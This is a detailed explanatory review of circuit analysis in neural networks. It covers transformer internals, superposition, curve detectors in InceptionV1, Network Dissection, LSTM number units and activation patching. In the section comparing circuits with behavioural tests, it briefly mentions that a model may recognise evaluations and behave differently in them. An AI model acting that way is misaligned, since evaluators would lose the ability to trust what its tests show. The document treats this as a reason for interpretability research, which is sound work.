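# Circuit analysis in transformer language models: methods, main results and who contributed what

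## Transformers, features and circuits

Circuit analysis explains a particular behaviour of a neural network by finding the internal parts that produce it and the connections between them. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer the computations inside neural networks. Developers choose a network's architecture, training procedure and data, and training then sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Circuit analysis is needed because someone can read every weight and still not know why the network gives one answer rather than another.

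Most circuit research today concerns decoder-only transformers, language models that process text from left to right and predict what comes next. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this architecture the standard design behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Researchers often work on GPT-2 small, a much smaller and older model that OpenAI released in 2019.

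### From a prompt to a prediction

Given the prompt "Nobel Peace", a competent model should continue with "Prize". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows GPT-2 splitting "Data visualization empowers" into four tokens, with "empowers" split into "em" and "powers". This example assumes that "Nobel" and "Peace" are one token each.

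The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for every entry in its vocabulary. In GPT-2 small, according to *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025), the vocabulary has 50,257 entries and each vector has 768 numbers. A second vector, which encodes the token's position, goes on top. The sum is the start of the residual stream at that position: a running total from which every later part of the model takes its input, and to which it adds its output. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention layer of 12 heads followed by an MLP layer, so the stream at the end is

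$$\text{final stream} = \text{embedding} + \text{outputs of 144 heads} + \text{outputs of 12 MLP layers}.$$

The stream does no processing of its own, which is why Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. (Each layer also rescales its input, a step called layer normalisation. Analysts usually treat the scale as fixed for a given prompt and leave it out of the equations.)

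Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. Each head computes three short vectors from the stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "Peace", the head compares the query there with the keys at "Nobel" and "Peace". The softmax function turns the comparison scores into weights that sum to one, say 0.95 for "Nobel" and 0.05 for "Peace". The head averages the two values with those weights, passes the result through an output matrix and adds it to the stream at "Peace", which now carries information about the word before it. A mask prevents each position from attending to later ones, so nothing about "Peace" can reach the position of "Nobel".

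An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, typically four for each dimension of the residual stream, so GPT-2 small has 3,072 per layer. A neuron multiplies the stream by its input weights, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function to the total. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero; GPT-2 uses a smoother variant. The neuron then multiplies its fixed output vector by the result and adds it to the stream. Because of the non-linearity, a neuron can respond to "Peace" preceded by "Nobel" but not to either word alone.

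After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at "Peace" into 50,257 scores called logits, one for every possible next token, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. Newer models follow the same sequence of steps, but some let several heads share keys and values, and some send each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs.

A single logit means little, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers therefore often measure the logit difference, which is the score of the right next token minus the score of a chosen wrong one. If "Prize" scores 4 points more than "Corps", the model gives it $e^4$, or about 55, times the probability. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that each head and each MLP layer contributes its own share of the logit difference,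 because the final stream is a sum and the last matrix is linear. An analyst can list these shares, but they measure only direct effects. A head that matters because a later neuron depends on it may have a share close to zero, and finding it requires tracing connections.

### Features, nodes and edges

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives examples from language models, such as "this token ends the phrase 'Eiffel Tower'", "this text is Python code" and "this text is a Bible verse". Nanda acknowledges that the term is fuzzy, and attempts to define it more precisely have had problems. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature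 as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a network has discovered that people have not. They lean towards the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, but concede that it is slightly circular. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way.

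Most researchers look for features as directions. A direction is a fixed list of numbers, one for each dimension of the activation vector. The dot product of the direction and the activation vector, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and summing the products, measures how strongly the feature is present. The simplest case is a single neuron, whose direction has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. The hypothesis that networks represent features this way has a good deal of support and several known exceptions, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation for some settings.

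A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of nodes (parts of the network) and edges (the connections between them) that together carry out some computation. This definition goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that made three claims, about features, circuits and their recurrence across networks. Each edge has a weight, which is positive if activity in the first node raises activity in the second and negative if it lowers it.

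In the image models studied in *Zoom In*, edges run between neighbouring layers. In a transformer, any part can act directly on any later part because both use the same residual stream. The strength of such a connection is the dot product of the vector the earlier part adds to the stream and the later part's input weights. For example, in a three-dimensional stream, if a head adds the vector (2, 0, 1) at any position that follows "Nobel" and a later neuron has input weights (1, 5, 2), the edge between them has weight 2×1 + 0×5 + 1×2 = 4. Edges into attention heads are harder to summarise because they can change which positions a head attends to as well as what it copies from them.

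### A circuit with three nodes

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a small hypothetical circuit for completing "Nobel Peace". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize", and no other part of the model matters. They don't specify weights, but with made-up numbers the circuit yields exact predictions.

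Let A be 1 if the previous token is "Nobel" and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 if the current token is "Peace". Both feed a neuron C, through edges of weight 4 and 3 and a constant of −4:

$$C = \max(0,\; 4A + 3B - 4).$$

Each unit of C adds 2 to the logit difference between "Prize" and "Corps". "Peace" on its own suggests "Peace Corps", so B also has a direct edge to the output, which subtracts 2.

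| Prompt | Edge from A to C | Total before ReLU | C | "Prize" minus "Corps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Peace | intact | 4 + 3 − 4 = 3 | 3 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Nobel Peace | cut | 0 + 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| World Peace | intact | 0 + 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| World Peace | cut | 0 + 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

Cutting the edge from A to C should move the logit difference from 4 to −2, which makes "Corps" about seven times as probable as "Prize". This prediction is much more specific than "the head is important". The explanation also implies that the damaged model will treat "Nobel Peace" exactly as it treats "World Peace", and that the cut will not affect "World Peace" at all. With the edge at half strength, C should fall to 1 and the two continuations should tie. If an experimenter made the cut in a real model and found the difference still at +1, some other route would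 have to be carrying information about "Nobel", and the proposed circuit would be incomplete. Olah and colleagues base their case for circuits as a scientific object on this kind of falsifiability, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to say what will change when someone edits its weights.

Removing the whole head would be a blunter experiment, since other parts of the model may use its output for other purposes.

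The nodes in this example are of mixed kinds, as they are in the research literature. A node can be a whole attention head, a whole MLP layer, a single neuron, or a learned feature, meaning a direction that a second network has extracted from the activations. Barez and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Researchers who want the circuit behind a general capability, such as comparing two numbers, mostly use heads and MLP layers as nodes and test the result on a set of prompts. Those who want to know how a model handled one particular prompt mostly use learned features. Coarse nodes keep the graph small (GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLP layers), but saying that an MLP layer matters explains little when the layer contains 3,072 neurons. Neurons are the obvious finer unit, but they turn out to work poorly as nodes.

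### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in an image classifier that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they checked that it was not responding to some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Most neurons in language models seem to be polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a study in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for some 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. Polysemanticity makes circuits even harder to interpret than single neurons. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the edge between them has one weight but represents 25 possible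 connections. The weight may be large because one of these connections is useful to the network and the other 24 are side effects, but the weight alone does not show which one is useful.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features share them. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated the effect in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees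 apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. This interference adds noise unless the network filters it out, so superposition helps only if features are rarely active at the same time. *Zoom In* describes an example in a real image model, where a layer with a clean car detector feeds a layer that spreads "car" over neurons devoted mainly to dogs. This works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture.

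Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite a result in which polysemantic neurons arose in networks that had enough neurons for every feature, so finding such neurons does not prove that a network had too few. Still, the hypothesis has shaped the tools. If features are directions spread across many neurons, a method that recovers those directions should give cleaner nodes than the neurons do. The sparse autoencoder is meant to do this. It is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

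### What a circuit adds to a saliency map or a test

Some ways of explaining a model take less work than circuit analysis and are enough for many purposes. One is a saliency map, which scores each part of the input by how much the output would shift if that part changed slightly. Applied to the three-node circuit on "Nobel Peace", with A and B as the inputs, it gives "Nobel" a score of 8 and "Peace" a score of 4. A second network, which has no neuron C and computes 8A + 4B − 8, produces the same logit difference on this prompt, 4, and the same saliency map. But in the first network "Nobel" favours "Prize" only when "Peace" follows, while in the second it does so whatever word follows. The map correctly identifies the words that matter but doesn't show how they combine. Saliency methods also have practical faults. Ferrando and colleagues collect findings that popular versions can be insensitive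 to changes in the model they are supposed to explain, that they disagree with one another, and that two of the best known are provably unreliable for predicting what a model would do on altered inputs.

Behavioural tests would easily separate those two networks if someone thought of the right prompt, but the difficulty is thinking of that prompt. For example, a model might have an attention head that looks for "Nobel" anywhere earlier in the text, not just one token back. It would pass every test built from "Nobel Peace" and "World Peace", but go wrong on a sentence about Alfred Nobel that mentions the Peace Corps. An analyst who had worked out what the head responds to could predict the error before anyone wrote the sentence. Barez and colleagues make the more general point that two models with the same outputs on a test may compute them in radically different ways, one robust and the other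 a brittle shortcut. They add that more test prompts may not help if a model has learned to recognise evaluations and behaves differently in them.

Circuit analysis requires access to a model's internal activations and a great deal of a researcher's time, while behavioural tests require only the model's outputs. Most current methods explain the choice of a single token, so behaviour over a long answer is still hard to capture. A circuit that passes its tests may also be only one of several mechanisms that produce the same behaviour.

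## The first circuits, in image models

Researchers found the first circuits in InceptionV1, an image classifier that a Google team introduced in 2014. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. It is a convolutional network, so it has no tokens, attention heads or residual stream. Each layer slides small grids of weights across the output of the layer before it. In this literature, a "neuron" is one such set of weights, applied at every position in the image, and InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons.

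### Visualising neurons at Google

An analyst can learn little from the weight between two neurons without knowing what each neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), from a team at Google, described a practical way to find out. The method starts from an image of random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect a chosen neuron's activation. It then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation and repeats both steps, 2,560 times for most of the published images. The final image shows what activates the neuron most.

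They credit the core idea to a 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues, and Mordvintsev's DeepDream pictures had made it famous in 2015. The hard part was getting recognisable images, because without constraints the procedure produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't resemble anything in a photograph. The team randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the image before each step, so that only patterns that still activated the neuron after small movements could build up. They also adjusted the image's spatial frequencies instead of its raw pixels, and scaled them so that fine detail didn't dominate.

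An easier method is to collect the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly, but this can confuse what the neuron responds to with something that merely accompanies it. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 conference talk, Olah gives the example of a neuron whose top photographs all show dog heads. The neuron might be detecting snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. The image optimised to activate the neuron contained a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which suggests that it detects whole dog heads.

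Optimised images can mislead too, because each shows only one extreme. When the Google team changed the procedure to favour several different images, a neuron that had seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads turned out to respond mainly to fur texture. The images for another neuron showed cats, foxes and cars. From cases like this, the team concluded that neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network, three years before the circuits researchers began publishing analyses of neurons. In 2018, Olah and Satyanarayan released Lucid, a free software library for making such images, with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

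### The Distill thread and its three claims

In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights, and Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata extended the work at OpenAI. The online journal Distill published the results between March 2020 and April 2021 as a "thread" of short articles on single circuits or small families of features. Distill invited critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields, ran the project through an open chat channel and described the articles as early-stage exploratory research.

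The opening essay, *Zoom In*, made three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The essay calls this universality.

The authors called all three claims speculative. They modelled them on the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. They acknowledged that others had already suggested versions of the first and third. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, had reported that networks trained only to classify scenes develop detectors for the objects in them. Other groups had found strongly correlated neurons in separately trained networks.

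Olah and colleagues acknowledged in the essay that their evidence for universality was anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in four well-known image models, along with "high-low frequency" detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other. Correlation between neurons in different models is weaker evidence than it appears, since a fur detector and a dog-body detector would also correlate. They thought circuits research could continue even if universality proved false, but researchers would then have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

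### How InceptionV1 detects a curve

The team used curves as a worked example of the second claim. Nearly everyone accepted that image models detect edges, but many doubted that they have neurons for ears or faces, and curves lie between the two. Ten neurons in layer mixed3b each respond to curves of one orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. The layer is close enough to the input that an analyst can trace every connection back to the pixels.

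The build-up takes several steps. The earliest neurons respond to edges and stripes at a given angle. Later ones combine these into lines and then into small, crude curves, and the mixed3b neurons combine lines and crude curves into full ones. Each connection in the last step is a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position of the two neurons. Between an early detector and a full detector of the same orientation, the positive weights themselves form a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around it. With invented numbers, a grid for an arch might be

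$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 & -1 & -1 & -1\\ -1 & 2 & 3 & 2 & -1\\ 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 2\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the early detector fires at strength 1 at five places along the arch, the full detector receives 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11, compared with at most 5 if the five places are in a horizontal row. The full detector therefore responds most strongly to small pieces of curve at the points where a large curve would pass. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so they suppress the full detector.

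The grids rotate with the orientation of the curve, so an analyst who understands one of the ten detectors largely understands the others. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the thread in his *Alignment Newsletter*, estimated that this symmetry reduces the work about fiftyfold when the same symmetry in earlier layers is included. The published grids simplify the real connection, which runs through two sets of weights with a ReLU between them. The authors multiplied the two sets together and ignored the ReLU. They also left a long tail of smaller weights unexplained.

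*Zoom In* gives seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Four concern behaviour:

- Optimised images come out as curves.
- The photographs that excite the neurons most contain curves in the expected orientation.
- Computer-drawn curves excite them, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly.
- When someone gradually rotates a photograph of a curve, one detector falls silent as the next begins to fire.

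The other three pieces of evidence depend on the circuit. We can read an algorithm for detecting curves from the incoming weights, the neurons that receive the output detect things made of curves, such as circles and spirals, and a version with weights set by hand also detects curves.

In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues examined one of the ten neurons in the most detail. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated it. Strong activations coincided with clear curves but were rare. The neuron fired in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images labelled as curves activated it weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this partly to labelling errors. They then weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency, as a rough measure of its influence on later layers, and found that clear and imperfect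 curves made up 55% of the total. Much of the remainder came from images in which Cammarata had seen no curve, though maps of what had activated the neuron showed faint curves in many of them. The evidence would be stronger if someone other than an author had sorted the images.

The same article also reports that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, and that the ten detectors left two large gaps in the range of orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors that had not shown up in individual neurons, and these filled in gaps.

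The most demanding of the seven tests was to rebuild the circuit by hand. For *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. According to Shah, the network had about 50,000 parameters, and Olah set them without looking at the originals. Its curve neurons responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's do, across a range of sizes and orientations, which a vague understanding of the circuit could not have achieved. However, the copy worked less well on varied colours and textures, so the original must do something that the copy leaves out.

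The thread also described larger circuits, including one that spans four layers and recognises dog heads. It has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to heads facing either way. Olah said in his talk that when the team tested this kind of circuit by removing the neuron for a right-facing head and neck, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right.

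### Cars among the dog detectors

The circuit that introduced superposition begins with a single neuron in a layer called mixed4c, which detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The circuit then spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

The network had separated cars from everything else in this dedicated neuron, then mixed them with dogs one layer later. The resulting polysemantic neurons therefore did not arise from a failure to separate the two concepts. Olah and colleagues inferred that the mixing saves neurons for other tasks. The mixing is directly visible in the weights, but the claim that it saves neurons is an interpretation.

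### Network Dissection

While the Google and OpenAI teams studied one model by hand, a group at MIT was measuring neurons automatically. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people had marked which pixels show which of more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each neuron, the method marks the places where its activation is in the top 0.5%, and compares that region with the region labelled for each concept. The score is the intersection over union:

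$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both regions}}{\text{area in either region}}.$$

A neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size need to share only about 8% of their area to pass it. The group also asked human raters whether the labels described what they saw. For neurons in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret at all, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden had few suitable labels for the simple patterns found there.

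In the paper's most important experiment for circuit research, Bau and colleagues tested whether single neurons are more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. An earlier paper had found that the two seemed equally interpretable. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of one layer, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of all 256. The rotation loses no information, because the network's next step could undo it, yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Individual neurons therefore had meanings that most directions lack, which gave some support to starting circuit analysis with neurons. The Google team had found informally that random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than neurons did.

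A label based on overlap doesn't show that the network uses the neuron. The MIT group tested whether it does by setting chosen neurons to zero in a network that classifies scenes (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*). The four neurons that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0% (chance is 50%). Removing the 20 most important neurons for ski resorts, out of 512 in the layer, cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy across all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

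These experiments gave stronger causal evidence about whole-network behaviour than most of the Distill thread, and the scoring method let researchers compare many models. But Network Dissection can find only the concepts in its dataset, so it would miss an unexpected feature such as the high-low frequency detector. It also labels neurons without explaining how earlier neurons combine to produce their responses, and that explanation was the main contribution of the OpenAI work.

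### Doubts about meaningful neurons

In 2020, many researchers doubted that neurons which looked meaningful really were, partly because image networks were known to rely on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues showed a standard network a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant, and it gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%. A neuron that seemed to detect heads might therefore be detecting fur. *Zoom In* replied that the debate lacked clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that correlates with an object. The paper's dog circuit is a better reply, because its neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side, and texture alone can't supply that information.

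Other researchers questioned whether selective neurons matter. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that a neuron's class selectivity, meaning how much its response differs between categories of image, was a poor guide to its importance. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, penalised selectivity during training. Removing almost all of it from one network lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, while penalising it in another raised accuracy by more than two points. These results refute the idea that networks need neurons devoted to single categories, but they have little bearing on curve detectors, which are not selective in this sense because curves appear in clocks, cups and wheels alike. The ski-resort experiment also shows that a measure of overall accuracy can miss neurons that are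 vital to one category.

The most direct challenge came from *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020), which examined a neuron in another image classifier, AlexNet. The neuron passes a common test for a monarch butterfly detector, because 59 of the 60 images that activate it most show monarchs. But a threshold that admits only those 60 images misses 95% of the 1,241 monarch images that the network classified correctly, and 72 of the 1,241 did not activate the neuron at all. At the lower threshold that best balances hits against false alarms, over 99% of the images above it showed something else. Volunteers also looked at images optimised for neurons in two hidden layers and consistently saw an object in fewer than 5% of cases. That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because volunteers were instructed to answer "no" to shared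 colours, shapes or textures, so a perfect curve detector would have failed.

The criticism of top images is sound, and it applies in part to the curve detectors, which also miss many of the images labelled as curves. *Curve Detectors* omits the standard plot of hits against false alarms, on the grounds that labelling errors among weak activations would dominate it. Gale and colleagues concede that how selective a neuron must be to count as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. For circuit analysis, it is more useful to ask what later neurons receive and how they use it, and the weights and the hand-written copy are better evidence of this than any set of photographs.

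Besides arguing that claims about small circuits are falsifiable, Olah and colleagues compared their work to early microscopy, which was qualitative but still changed biology. Critics also wanted falsifiable claims, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warned against the intuitive appeal of single neurons. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, including around 80% of those in the early layers. The thread's claim that a typical neuron or direction is understandable therefore went well beyond the neurons the team had explained.

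### Why "mechanistic"

At the time, most interpretability research on image models produced saliency maps, which a growing number of papers were finding unreliable. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from this saliency-map research, and first used the term publicly in the Distill thread. *Zoom In* uses the phrase "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

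The word marked a real difference within computer vision, but the distinction was less clear in language research, where academics had been studying neurons and other internal parts of models since about 2016. Several members of the team took the term to Anthropic, where they began studying language models in 2021, and it has since acquired other meanings.

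## Academic studies of language models and the origin of activation patching

Academics had been studying the internals of language models since about 2016 and held the first workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. They started with recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a memory of earlier words, and moved on to transformers as those replaced them. They described single neurons, attention heads and MLP layers in detail, and developed activation patching, the intervention on which most later circuit research depends.

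### Two neurons that store a subject's number

An English verb has to agree with its subject even when another noun stands between them, as in "the boy near the cars greets the guy". Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, investigated how a recurrent network manages this. Their network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), in which each unit stores a number and updates it at every word:

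$$\text{new memory} = f \times \text{old memory} + i \times \text{new information}.$$

At each word, the network computes a forget gate *f* and an input gate *i*, both between 0 and 1. To carry "singular" from "boy" to "greets", a unit needs *i* near 1 at "boy". After that, *f* should stay near 1 and *i* near 0 until the verb.

Lakretz and colleagues studied a model with 1,300 units in two layers, which another group had trained on Wikipedia. They set each unit to zero in turn and counted how often the model still preferred the correct verb form. Zeroing either of two units lowered this count more than zeroing any other unit.

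| Sentence opening | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boys near the car" | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| "The boy near the cars" | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |

Chance is 50%, and no other unit's removal consistently brought accuracy that low on the hard sentences. Removing either unit had little effect on short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". Ten further units store whether the most recent noun is singular or plural, which is enough for these sentences, and removing all ten lowered accuracy. On a set of natural sentences, removing unit 776 cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect, so it would have been easy to miss.

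To find what controls the gates, the researchers looked for units whose activity predicted how many phrases were still open at each word. One of these, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb, even across a relative clause, and then its activity drops sharply. Compared with the two number units' other inputs, unit 1150 has extreme weights, strongly positive into their forget gates and strongly negative into their input gates. While it is active, it therefore preserves the stored number and keeps out the number of any noun in between.

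Lakretz and colleagues called this a "neural circuit" a year before *Zoom In*. It fits the later definition because it has identified nodes and signed edges between them. The evidence is better for the number units than for the edges from unit 1150, which they read from the weights but did not test by cutting. They tested the syntax units only by removing the whole group.

### Attention heads that follow syntax

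Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, studied BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words and can attend in both directions. They treated each of its 144 attention heads as a ready-made classifier. For a given word, the other word that received the most attention counted as the head's prediction of a grammatically related word. They scored these predictions on newspaper sentences labelled with grammatical relations, and compared the scores with those of a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

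One head in the eighth layer linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the rule. Another linked words like "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7%. Other relations showed almost no gain, and across all relations the best single head reached 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for a simple baseline. A small classifier that combined every head's attention with information about the words reached 77%, so BERT's attention contains a good deal of syntactic information, spread over many heads.

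An attention pattern doesn't show that the model uses what a head attends to. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of the attention goes to a token that only marks the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues estimated that changing this attention would alter BERT's output very little. They suspect that a head attends to the marker when its usual function does not apply.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested the importance of heads in translation models by removing them from the encoder, the half that processes the source sentence. They found three roles among the most influential of its 48 heads: attending to a neighbouring word, to a grammatically related word, or to the rarest word in the sentence. They then multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate and trained the model further with a penalty on open gates. On one English–Russian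 dataset, closing 38 gates lowered BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, by 0.15 points. On film subtitles, a model with four encoder heads left scored within 0.25 points of the full model. The gates on heads with positional and syntactic roles closed last.

This is causal evidence, but the encoder kept training as its gates closed, so the surviving heads could take over work from the others. (The researchers froze the decoder, the other half of the model, to stop it from doing the same.) The result therefore shows that an encoder can work with ten heads, but not that the original encoder relied on only ten. Later work has continued to find both specialisation and redundancy. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), for instance, reports that in a simplified theoretical model, two variants of attention need only about one head per hidden feature.

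### MLP layers as memories

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, but had received less study than attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. Each neuron's input weights act as a key *k*, its output vector acts as a value *v*, and the layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

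where *x* is the layer's input and *f* the non-linear function. So far this only renames the parts of a neuron. The empirical claim is that keys match recognisable patterns in the text, while values promote words likely to come next.

To test the first half, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 sentence openings in the training data that activated it most, and asked graduate students to note any pattern that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. Patterns in the lower layers mostly concerned wording, such as openings that end in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers more often concerned meaning, such as openings about television series.

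For the second half, the researchers computed which token each value promoted most and checked whether it was the next word in the neuron's top example. The tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and matched for up to 3.5% of neurons in higher layers. Random guessing would match 0.0004% of the time, so the effect is real, but on this strict test it appears in a small minority of neurons.

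The evidence on keys relies on the examples that activate each neuron most, a method Gale and colleagues had criticised in studies of image neurons. The students also found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, as expected if many neurons are polysemantic. A single memory rarely determines a prediction. In at least 68% of cases, the token that a layer promoted most was not the top token for any of its neurons. The approach is still in use, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

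### How activation patching works

Top examples and attention patterns are correlational. So are probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property, such as a noun's number, from a model's activations. A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information. Activation patching tests for use, by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure:

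1. **Clean run.** Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its internal activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
3. **Patched run.** Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one part, such as an attention head, with the saved one. Everything after that part recomputes as usual.
4. **Measurement.** Calculate how far the output has moved back towards "Paris".

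Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The share of the effect restored is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1-(-2)}{4-(-2)} = \frac{3}{6} = 0.5.$$

Repeating this for every head and layer gives a map of where the difference between the two prompts matters. The shares need not add up to 1. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit described earlier, with "World Peace" as the corrupted prompt, copying the head's output restores the full effect, and so does copying the neuron's, because one feeds the other. (Path patching, a later refinement, tests a single connection.)

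The direction of copying also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish denoising, which copies clean activations into a corrupted run to find what is sufficient, from noising, which does the reverse to find what is necessary. If the corrupted prompt for the same circuit is "World Bank", copying the clean output of the "Nobel" head into the corrupted run changes nothing, because the neuron also needs "Peace". Copying the head's corrupted output into the clean run lowers the logit difference from 4 to −2. When either of two parts is enough on its own, noising only one of them has no effect, but denoising can identify both.

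A patch can reveal only the parts of a model that handle whatever differs between the prompts. Replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that process landmarks. Replacing it with its Italian translation locates the parts that process which language the prompt is in, and the parts that recall where the Colosseum is may show no effect.

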